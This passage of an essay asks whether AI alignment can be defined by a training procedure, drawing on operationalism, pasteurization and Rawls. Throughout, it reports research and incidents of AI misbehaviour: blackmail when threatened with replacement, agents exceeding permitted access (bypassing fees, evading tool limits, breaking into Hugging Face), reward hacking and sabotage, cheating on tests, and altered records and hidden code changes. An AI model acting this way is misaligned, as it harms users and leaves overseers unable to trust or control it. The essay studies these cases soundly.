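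Betley and colleagues tried several variations to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Training on the same insecure code did no comparable harm if the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. They therefore think the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than the code itself. A programmer who secretly plants flaws in a customer's software probably behaves badly in other ways too, and the model seems to have made the same generalization.

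The effect also appears without code. The researchers instructed another model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which produced many numbers like 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction, and it became misaligned, most strongly on questions formatted like the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four models, two of them from Alibaba, and alignment scores fell in all four.

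The experiment is hard to dismiss as a test of the definition, even though few developers would knowingly train an assistant on thousands of sabotaged programs, and a model that says terrible things in answer to a question may never do any of them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o went through everything OpenAI did to align it, and later training can't change that. If going through that process is what makes a model aligned, then this model is still aligned even when it recommends enslaving humanity.

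### When the safety training comes last

One reply is that alignment training has to come last, so that it can repair whatever happened earlier. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation.

The repair almost eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions after 10,000 examples. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. That rate is still very low, and one could fairly call the result a success for alignment training, but a model with millions of users would give misaligned answers every day if many of them asked for this format.

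Mixing good and bad examples in a single training set removed less of the misalignment and hid it better. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

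MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, using a set-up much closer to how companies train their products. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code, though the training had rewarded neither behavior.

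The researchers then applied standard RLHF safety training using chat-style prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but continued to misbehave on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps by itself.

This is stronger evidence than the insecure-code experiments because the tasks were real and the safety training was a kind developers rely on. But we can't infer from it how often the same thing happens by accident, because the researchers supplied the cheats and used tasks where cheating was possible.

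MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. If the model has been told that cheating is fine on a task, learning to cheat there gives it less reason to act like a generally dishonest assistant.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in more detail and found that the unwanted behaviour can remain and be triggered by some prompts. They first trained GPT-4.1 on innocent questions and answers that matched Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The model then gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts with the same unusual formatting as the training set. The researchers repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".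 Most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did when it was included. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, led the models to give the name in a substantial share of answers.

These were small, artificial experiments, and the results varied a lot between runs. Inoculation worked better when a model was trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning. In an experiment where GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1. Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced the problem.

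Developers can improve the training, and a definition could require the improved version. But MacDiarmid and colleagues only discovered that chat prompts were too narrow by testing the model on something else.

### Hidden objectives and real incidents

Some researchers have trained hidden flaws into models to see whether others can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Its objective seemed to be doing whatever a reward model would score highly.

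Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using methods such as searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and provoking it with unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, didn't find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models. Each has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and denies it when asked. The training strongly affected how easily auditors could find the behaviour. It was easier to find when the researchers had implanted it through invented documents than when they had used demonstrations of it, and harder when they had trained the model more effectively not to confess.

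Because the researchers planted these flaws, the audits don't measure how common hidden objectives are in ordinary models. They do support the claim that training is evidence, since an auditor who can read the training data has an advantage over one who can only chat with the model. But the useful evidence is in the details of the data, not in the fact that the training took place.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions by its model Claude that no one at the company intended. In different cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or used link-shortening services to avoid the limits on one of its tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world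 impact.

Nobody planted these behaviours, so the incidents show that a model can go through a leading company's post-training and still do things the company doesn't want. They can't show how often this happens, because people report the cases they notice and not the thousands of uneventful tasks. They also don't show whether other training would have prevented these behaviours, or answer Christiano's question of whether the model was trying to do what its user asked. A model that gets around a fee to fetch some data may well have been trying to do so.

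### Evidence that the training works

Post-training is still useful evidence of good behaviour despite these failures. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions until they fine-tuned it on insecure code. When they fine-tuned two versions of an Alibaba model on the same code, the version that had only been pretrained gave misaligned answers more often than the one that had also been post-trained. Post-training may therefore have offered some protection, though Betley and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the exact figures.

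Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide much broader evidence of this kind. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). An agent would propose a method, use it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and get back the model's scores on three to five tests of the problem. It could repeat this process for up to two days.

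To score a method, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved on each test:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{best possible score} - \text{score before}}$$

A model that goes from 60 to 80 on a test with a maximum of 100 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the shares of the gap closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on one test alone. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

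For each problem, the researchers kept one further test hidden from the agents. The leading method improved on the untrained model's score on this test for all ten problems. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always to longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. In a separate trial, an agent trained an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored close to the released version on the ten problems.

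This shows that post-training can reduce a failure in situations the training didn't cover. It also shows that the choice of method matters a lot, because the winning method was one of roughly 150 that the agents tried. When agents trained models for a single test, the improvement didn't generalize. In 2.4% of the runs, the researchers caught an agent cheating, for instance by building training data that imitated the test. All of these methods were post-training, and Chen and colleagues sorted the good ones from the bad by testing the resulting models.

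In earlier experiments, models from several companies resorted to blackmail when a scenario threatened them with replacement. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests, but posts on its Alignment Science Blog also describe new failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on someone else's behalf.

Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good tests, and training may do less for problems that don't. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) think average scores hide failures in cases where values conflict, people reasonably disagree or important information is missing. For example, if a security expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability, the researchers want the model to find out whether the expert is authorized to test that system. Across 91 such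 invented prompts, four current models responded as the researchers wanted only 13.7% of the time. Some people would find a model that checks like this annoying, so the low figure partly reflects the researchers' view of what a good answer is.

### Good behaviour without post-training

Under a procedure-based definition, a model without the training also can't be aligned, however it behaves. The first evidence against this is that pretrained models behaved better when Askell and colleagues gave them a prompt of 14 made-up conversations. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before they had any tests to tailor it to. It barely changed large models' performance on other tasks, but it made small models worse at them.

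Askell and colleagues then used a method they called context distillation. They fine-tuned a model so that, without the prompt, it assigned nearly the same probabilities to each next word as the original model did with the prompt. This worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations directly. Under the definition, if the fine-tuning counts as alignment training, only the fine-tuned model can be aligned, even though the aim was for it to give the same answers as the original model with the prompt.

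With Lin and colleagues' short prompt, the pretrained version of Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 for answer quality, while the version its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 4.44. The fine-tuned model also gave a user the false answer that Facebook had not changed its name. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model forget things it learned in pretraining.

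*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) tried to use prompts to make pretrained models reproduce the answers of their alignment-trained versions. The answers became closer as the prompt contained more relevant examples, until they overlapped substantially. However, some of the examples were answers from the trained model, so the method required the training to have been done already.

All of this is better evidence about style and ordinary helpfulness than about alignment in a fuller sense. The tests were mostly single requests, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' model also looked fine in chat. A prompt is also easier to override than training and usually less effective, so someone building a product today has good reasons to use post-training.

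Changes to pretraining can also affect behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* reports experiments on several models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on text that included different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Documents about AI behaving badly raised the scores. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

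According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says that its newer models no longer do it. This is the company's own diagnosis, but it fits the results of the pretraining experiment.

A defender of the definition who counts pretraining as part of the alignment procedure would have to say which pretraining counts, because every language model has been pretrained, including the ones that scored 45%. The researchers picked out the better documents by looking at how the models behaved afterwards.

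## Does defining alignment by training repeat operationalism's errors? The arguments since 2022

Defining alignment by training requires saying which training counts, and in practice people decide that by looking at how the trained models behave. Bridgman's critics found much the same difficulty in his view that a concept is only a set of operations. Physicists, for example, need some idea of temperature to choose between thermometers.

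Hardly anyone seems to have made this comparison in print. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes Bridgman and repeats Hasok Chang's complaint that Bridgman reduced meaning to measurement, but it is about experimental practice across machine learning. *How to specify an alignment target*, an essay from the blog Working Through AI, comes closer to this criticism but doesn't mention Bridgman. It discusses the assistant that Anthropic trained in 2022 to be helpful and harmless. Anthropic didn't define either word in detail and had crowd workers rate the answers, so the essay concludes that the two aims were "ultimately defined in terms of the how".

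Gillies, Hempel and Russell were writing about measurement, and none of them applied their objections to training. If applied to training, the objections only count against someone who thinks "aligned" means nothing more than having had the training.

### Training that can't fail

Gillies pointed out that under strict operationalism no measure can be invalid. Similarly, if alignment is defined by training, no properly completed training can leave a model misaligned. If "aligned" means "has been through RLHF", asking whether RLHF aligned a model is the same as asking whether RLHF took place. The answer could still be no, because a run can crash halfway or an engineer can load the wrong data, just as a physicist can misread a thermometer. But once the run has finished properly, nothing the model does afterwards can make the answer no.

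People who investigate AI systems don't use the word this way. In 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the evaluator METR called this a "misalignment incident". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes one agent that described the break-in as "outside intended scope" and then argued for continuing because its peers were doing it. The agents had presumably been through OpenAI's post-training. METR based its description on what the agents did. Under a procedure-based definition, it would have had to check the training records instead.

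Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule multiplies concepts, since every new thermometer would measure a new kind of temperature. Similarly, under a strict procedure-based definition of alignment, a developer that switches from RLHF to DPO because it is cheaper has started to give its models a different property, rather than found a cheaper way to align them. Russell's version of the objection is a bigger problem for the definition. If two rulers define two lengths, then two groups of labellers define two alignments, and so does one group working at two different times.

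A defender could reply with a list, so that a model is aligned if it has had RLHF, DPO, or training from written principles. When someone invents a new method, the defender has to decide whether to add it. If they add it because it serves the same purpose as the others, then that purpose defines alignment. Bridgman let physicists use one word for two procedures if the results agree wherever both procedures are possible. The equivalent rule here would let two training methods share the name "alignment" if they produce models that behave alike. That rule is sensible, but it judges alignment by behaviour rather than by training procedure.

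Russell's main objection was that scientists judge some measures to be better than others, which makes sense only if the measures are of the same thing. Researchers compare training methods in the same way. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) asks whether preference optimization optimizes for people's preferences. It judges this by users' average utility, meaning how much they value the answers they get. In one constructed case, the best possible model achieves higher average utility than the RLHF model, by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter for how consistently people choose what they value more.

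A small made-up example shows how RLHF can fall short on this yardstick. Three people compare answers A and B:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Second person | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | B |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.67 | |

A wins two comparisons out of three. A reward model that fits these choices scores A higher, and training on that score makes A more likely, although B is worth more on average across people. The comparisons record which answer each person picked but not how much the choice mattered to them.

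If alignment is defined by a training procedure, a model trained with that procedure is fully aligned, and no other method can align it better. A defender of the definition could borrow Bridgman's reply about watches and call another method more useful rather than better at aligning. But that method would be more useful for giving people what they want, which is roughly what "alignment" meant before the redefinition.

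Over-optimization shows that extra training can make a model's answers worse, so it also wouldn't help to treat alignment as a matter of degree and say that more training means more alignment. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes OpenAI as using RLHF to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", but OpenAI can't mean by "more aligned" that the models have had more training.

### Measuring a thing and making it

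Bridgman's operations measure a property, whereas training produces one. Objections to his theory of measurement might therefore seem not to apply to defining alignment by training.

The difference makes the procedure-based definition worse than Bridgman's, which at least required measuring a table to say how long it was. Wedgwood's figures for high temperatures were far too large, but they depended on how hot the kiln was, which is why Daniell could find them wrong. "Has been through RLHF" doesn't depend on how the model turned out, and is equally true of a model that flatters its users and one that corrects them.

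"Vaccinated" and "immune" differ in the same way. "Vaccinated" describes what a nurse did to someone, and "immune" describes the condition of that person's body. We need both words because some people don't respond to a vaccine and others become immune by catching the disease. In a vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then count how many in each group fall ill. If "immune" meant "vaccinated", they would know the result before the trial began. The flattering Model A from the first section is like someone who caught the disease despite being vaccinated. Model B, which was frank when given the right prompt, is like someone with a little natural immunity that may not last.

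Training causes much of a model's behaviour, whereas a thermometer reading doesn't heat a kiln. This supports the claim that training is evidence of alignment, because knowing the cause of something is often a good way to predict it. Schools accept vaccination records without testing anyone's blood because researchers have tested whether vaccines prevent illness. The researchers couldn't have tested this if "vaccinated" meant "immune".

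Measuring and producing are harder to separate for preferences than for temperature. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that asking people what they prefer partly creates the preference. People favour a medical treatment more if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A labeller's ranking therefore depends partly on how the developer asked for it.

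AI systems may also change what people want after training. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. The assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and updates it a little at each step, while the user drifts towards the assistant's estimate:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t, \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t)$$

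Here $\lambda$ is how fast the assistant learns and $\alpha$ is how strongly it influences the user. (The full model also includes friends, experience and chance.) Suppose the user's position on some question is 1, the assistant's estimate is 0, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After one step, the estimate rises to 0.1 and the user moves to 0.8. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, and two thirds of that reduction is because the user changed. Someone who compared only the assistant with its user would think the assistant was getting better at its job.

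Tomašev and colleagues warn that assistants of this kind could hold people to old values when circumstances have changed. The model is simplified and doesn't show how strong such influence is in reality. But such influence is a problem for definitions that state a goal as well as those that name a procedure, because "what the user wants" is ambiguous if the assistant helps to determine it. Someone who defines alignment by the goal has to say whether they mean what the user wanted before or after the assistant influenced them, and whether the user would approve of the change.

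A related difficulty, Großmann argues, is that intentions are hard to observe and easy to reconstruct afterwards, so people can call almost any harmful result "unintended" and therefore misaligned. His example is an AI that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later did great damage, a definition based on eventual consequences would make that AI misaligned in retrospect, although it did exactly what everyone wanted at the time. Because any model could become misaligned if things went badly enough, a goal defined this loosely is as hard to test as a procedure-based definition, which allows no trained model to be misaligned. Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted.

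### Several aims under one word

Much of the criticism since 2022 concerns what people take "alignment" to mean when companies apply the term to their products. In December 2022, the month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*. He defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want, and said he worked on it mainly because he thought AI had a 10–20% chance of causing a catastrophe such as human extinction. He was glad that researchers could test their ideas on existing products. But he worried that if companies presented very cautious chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people who found the chatbots annoying would come to see the whole problem as "making AI systems inoffensive".

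Christiano distinguishes being able to steer a system from deciding where to steer it. If researchers solved the technical problem, one developer could make a model that writes sexual content and another could make one that refuses, and both models would be aligned with their designers.

Some of Christiano's readers thought the backlash had begun. One said that Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator, prompting some users to start training their own models. Another wanted OpenAI to state in ChatGPT's interface that the model was aligned to raters OpenAI had selected, so that frustrated users would blame the company and not the idea of steering a model. A third complained that alignment now meant making AI express the correct politics. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT. Comments on a blog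 post are weak evidence about the wider public, but these show people inferring what "alignment" means from the products it is applied to. A procedure-based definition would make that inference correct, because whatever the company's training put into the model would count as alignment.

Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, replied that he did not disagree with Christiano about the backlash, but he objected to the suggestion that work on existential risk is separate from current uses of AI. He thought that present harms matter in themselves, and that solving them would teach researchers things they need later. For example, building a good recommender system requires working out what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. In his view, safety researchers had caused more of the hostility by dismissing people who work on present harms.

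Casper seems right that the two kinds of work overlap, and Christiano's post allows for it. They disagree about what researchers should work on and whom they should befriend. Neither thinks that a model becomes aligned by going through a company's training.

Christiano's definition leaves the choice of aims to designers, which some critics see as the problem. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom describing alignment as getting AI systems to serve what "the people building them are seeking to achieve", and observes that the builders are private companies. Others have compared "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that many groups can support because each gives it its own meaning.

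Before RLHF can begin, someone has to choose which behaviours matter and who decides what they mean. A developer can ask labellers for the "better" of two answers or for the more honest one, and in either case can write a definition or let labellers use their own. For the business plan with the faulty sum, a labeller with no guidance might think the encouraging answer is better, while a labeller with a written rule that honest answers must mention errors would pick the correction. "RLHF" covers all four arrangements, so defining alignment as RLHF leaves out the choices that determine what the model learns.

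Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize something that most of these arrangements share, which is the reliance on preferences. They attribute four assumptions to a loose "preferentist" approach:

- People act more or less to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences.
- A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and developers should design and judge AI systems by that standard.
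- An AI aligned with one person satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think all four fail in general. A single number can't represent the preferences of someone who is unable to rank two options, such as a career and a marriage. Preferences also change, and they may adapt to an addiction or to oppressive surroundings. But they accept that learning from preferences can work for a limited system. When people shop for groceries, plan a trip or check mathematics homework, they usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a reward model can capture these trade-offs well enough.

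Difficulties begin when a system works for someone across many situations. A labeller who compares two answers judges how well each one follows the instructions, but not how the user is doing over the longer term. Suppose a man asks his assistant for more wine every Friday, having told it in January that he wants to drink less. Each delivery is what he asked for, and labellers who saw only the Friday requests would approve of every one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles. The man's assistant would follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate.

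"A good assistant" is about as vague as "what people want", and people will disagree about whether a good assistant mentions January. But they would be disagreeing about what AI systems should aim at, and defining alignment as preference optimization would end that argument merely by choosing what a word means. The definition could take hold without anyone proposing it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with values and reports that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

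Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that researchers use the word for at least three ideals. They sort them by what is supposed to be aligned and with what:

| Ideal | What researchers want to align | With what | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure on particular tasks | The developer's intentions | A chatbot invents a fact |
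| Social judiciousness | AI systems in use, together with their surroundings | Some outside moral or social standard | A recommender gets the clicks its designers wanted, and its users become addicted |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future system is optimizing for | Targets that don't lead to a takeover | A system hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

These ideals can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable at tasks and may reduce misinformation. But a researcher who fears a takeover may object that this training also helps the model understand its situation, which makes it better at deceiving its overseers. Training a model to write reasoning that doesn't look bad may please users but also teach the model to conceal its intentions.

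Jha and colleagues infer that no single ideal of alignment could include all three, since a step towards one can be a step away from another. This doesn't quite follow, because a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, and we don't conclude that there is no such thing as health. Their practical advice still holds, since an auditor checking a model for "alignment" needs to know whether to look for demographic bias or test whether the model can copy itself to other computers.

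One of their labels, "Alignment as Fine-Tuning", sounds like a procedure-based definition. They apply it to the usage that came with InstructGPT, which they treat as a kind of task reliability. But on their account, a model is aligned in this sense if its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers desire, so the definition does not include fine-tuning.

### Working definitions and statements of aim

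The best case for letting training define alignment starts from how vague the goal is. Nobody can run an experiment on "what people want" until someone turns it into data and scores. *How to specify an alignment target* divides this work into three steps. A developer begins with an idea, such as helpfulness, then writes a detailed specification that other people can discuss, and finally translates it into something a model can learn from, such as ranked answers or written principles. By the last step the idea is part of a training procedure, which people can inspect in ways they can't inspect the idea itself. If a decade of argument about human values hasn't produced a definition, using the one engineers already have may seem more scientific.

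Researchers do need a working definition, but it doesn't have to name any training procedure. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the problem as the gap between what developers want and the stand-in they train the model on. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets its standard partly by an outcome, which is avoiding a takeover by AI systems that is flagrantly contrary to what their designers and users intend. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) defines alignment by how a system's behaviour is distributed over possible situations, and explicitly denies that it is a property of "training procedures alone". All three definitions are less exact than "has been through DPO", but they are less likely to specify the wrong thing.

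Feest views psychologists' operational definitions as provisional. Someone who defends defining alignment by training can keep most of the benefits by treating that definition as provisional too. A developer can say "for this project, we'll count a model as aligned if labellers prefer its answers to the old model's" and later find that labellers were rewarding flattery. Researchers who worry about takeover can't yet experiment on generally superhuman systems, so many study whether current models have acceptable preferences. Jha and colleagues similarly suggest calling this "Preference Alignment", so that people can ask separately whether progress on it is progress towards avoiding a takeover. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to keep these questions separate, arguing that progress towards general intelligence currently favours operational rigor, while alignment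 depends more on clear concepts and on understanding the systems.

Another defence is that critics have misunderstood the phrase "alignment technique", and that people who call RLHF an alignment technique are only describing its purpose.

This is true of most people who use the phrase. *Beyond the Black Box* discusses, in its chapter on the "Alignment Stage", whether robust alignment is mathematically achievable at all, and describes RLHF and similar methods as "empirically effective but theoretically fragile". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. People who thought alignment was the training couldn't have these doubts about models that have had that training.

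But this defence only clears the people who use the phrase. It doesn't support the definition, because it relies on the claim that they don't define alignment as training. It also leaves a practical problem. A newcomer who hears that RLHF is an alignment technique doesn't learn how it works or whether it succeeds, and may assume that it does succeed. "Aligned model" is more misleading than "alignment technique", because calling a model aligned when it has only been trained with such a technique is like calling a patient cured because they have taken a drug.

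### Words that rightly name a process

People accept that some words mean that something has been through a process. Milk is pasteurized, for example, if a dairy has heated it to a high enough temperature for long enough, such as 72°C for 15 seconds. If a worker later contaminates the milk, it is unsafe but still pasteurized. Engineers could decide to use "aligned" in the same way.

"Pasteurized" works well as a name for a process because we have a separate word, "safe", for the result. In the 1950s American health officials raised the minimum temperature for the slower, half-hour method from 143 to 145°F. Researchers had found that the bacterium that causes Q fever could survive the old temperature, so properly pasteurized milk might still make people ill. If "safe" had meant "pasteurized", the officials would have had no reason to change the process. Pasteurization is also specific enough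 for an inspector to check, whereas "alignment training" covers methods that differ in their data, their judges and the order of their steps.

Engineers already have words that describe how a model was trained, such as "post-trained" and "preference-optimized", just as "pasteurized" describes how milk was treated. Using "aligned" in the same way would add nothing to these and would take away the word for the goal, which corresponds to "safe" for milk. Adopting a new word for the goal would remove most of this objection. But people would still understand "aligned" in its older sense, and a company that sold "aligned" models would benefit from the confusion.

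A better argument from pasteurization is that nobody can test every carton of milk. Großmann cites several mathematical results that show a similar limit for AI. For sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether a model satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every input, and nobody can certify this from a finite number of observations when the range of inputs is unlimited. If inspecting the finished model can't show whether it is aligned, a regulator might sensibly inspect how the developer made it.

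These are worst-case results, as Großmann notes, and don't rule out useful checks on particular systems. They do give regulators a reason to look at training as well as behaviour. But training records are evidence of alignment, and only as strong as the known connection between that kind of training and good behaviour. Dairies can rely on time and temperature because biologists know what heat does to bacteria. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how preference optimization affects a model's behaviour in situations unlike its training, and Großmann thinks that training can't guarantee alignment any more than inspection can. Even where testing can't establish whether a model is aligned, it doesn't follow that "aligned" means "trained in a certain way".

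### When a fair procedure makes the result right

Sometimes a procedure makes a result right, rather than only providing evidence that it is. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three cases in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). If several people want equal slices of a cake, they can have the person who cuts it take the last slice. Equal slices are the right result by a standard separate from the procedure, and the procedure reliably produces them. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime, but even a trial that follows every rule can convict an innocent person. Gambling is pure procedural justice. If people freely place fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair, and there is no separate standard for who should have won.

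If alignment were like gambling, a procedure-based definition would be correct. Alignment is most like gambling when the question is whose values an AI should follow, because people disagree deeply about values and there may be no independent list of correct ones to check a choice against. Großmann discusses a proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. *How to specify an alignment target* compares the question to politics. If asked how a country should be run, many people would name a way of making decisions, such as representative democracy, rather than their own preferences, and they would accept results they had voted against.

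Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming that one system of values is correct, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That problem is smaller, though, because people who can't agree on who should have the last lifeboat seat can often agree to draw lots. The harder objection is that a fair vote can have a terrible result. If a properly run assembly decided that AI systems should deceive foreigners, few people would say that the vote had made it right. So even a fair procedure probably needs some limits from outside it.

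Current training has a weak claim to be such a procedure. The labellers and researchers whose judgements shaped InstructGPT may have judged well, but the model's future users had no say in choosing them. *How to specify an alignment target* describes present practice as laboratories deciding what is best for their own systems, under some cultural and legal pressure. OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people for a revision of its published rules for model behaviour, but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

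Whether a model follows the values that people have chosen is more like the question of the defendant's guilt in the trial. The standard is separate from the procedure, and a carefully conducted procedure can still produce the wrong result. Suppose a fair assembly decides that an assistant must point out errors that would cost its user money. The developer trains a model on that rule, but the model praises the business plan with the faulty sum. The assembly's fairness may have made this the right rule, but neither that fairness nor the developer's care means the model followed it.

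One proposal would combine the choosing and the training. Leike has suggested recording small groups of randomly selected citizens as they discuss questions of value with expert testimony and help from AI. Developers would train a language model on the recordings and have it simulate such discussions on millions of new questions. This could produce decisions far faster than real assemblies could. But Rawls observed that under pure procedural justice people have to carry out the procedure, because there is no other way to tell what the fair result is. For example, we can't declare someone the winner of a bet that nobody placed. The simulation's predictions of what citizens would have decided can be wrong, so somebody would need to check them against real assemblies' answers to some of the same questions.

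## Measuring alignment separately from training, 2021 to 2026

A developer who judges a model by its behaviour rather than its training record needs a test of that behaviour, but if the test score defines alignment, nobody can say that the test has missed something. Suppose a company calls a model aligned if it passes 90% of the items on an alignment benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. This improves on a procedure-based definition in one way, because a model that flatters its users can fail. But it repeats Boring's claim that intelligence is what the tests test. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 included none for sycophancy. If "aligned" had meant passing those tests, the GPT-4o update would have been aligned, and its flattery would have been no reason to add another test.

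### Construct validity comes to machine learning

Psychologists avoided this problem by treating a score as evidence about a construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) urged computer scientists to do the same in *Measurement and Fairness*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. They thought that people who build computer systems often confuse an attribute with their chosen measure of it, and that this confusion causes many unfair results.

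One of their examples is a kind of model that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of care to estimate need. But Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. If "need" had been defined as cost, these selections would not have counted as mistakes.

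Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity. They can be applied to a score for honesty that comes from asking raters which of two answers is more honest:

| Aspect | Question | For the honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | A model known for inventing facts should not come top |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the attribute and nothing else? | Raters see the answer but not what the model believes |
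| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with sound measures of the same thing? | They should agree with a check that doesn't use raters |
| Discriminant validity | Do they pick up other attributes? | Polite answers should not win because they are polite |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Users of high-scoring models should catch fewer lies later |
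| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what researchers have good reason to believe? | Scores should fall if a developer trains a model to deceive |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers may start training models to sound honest |

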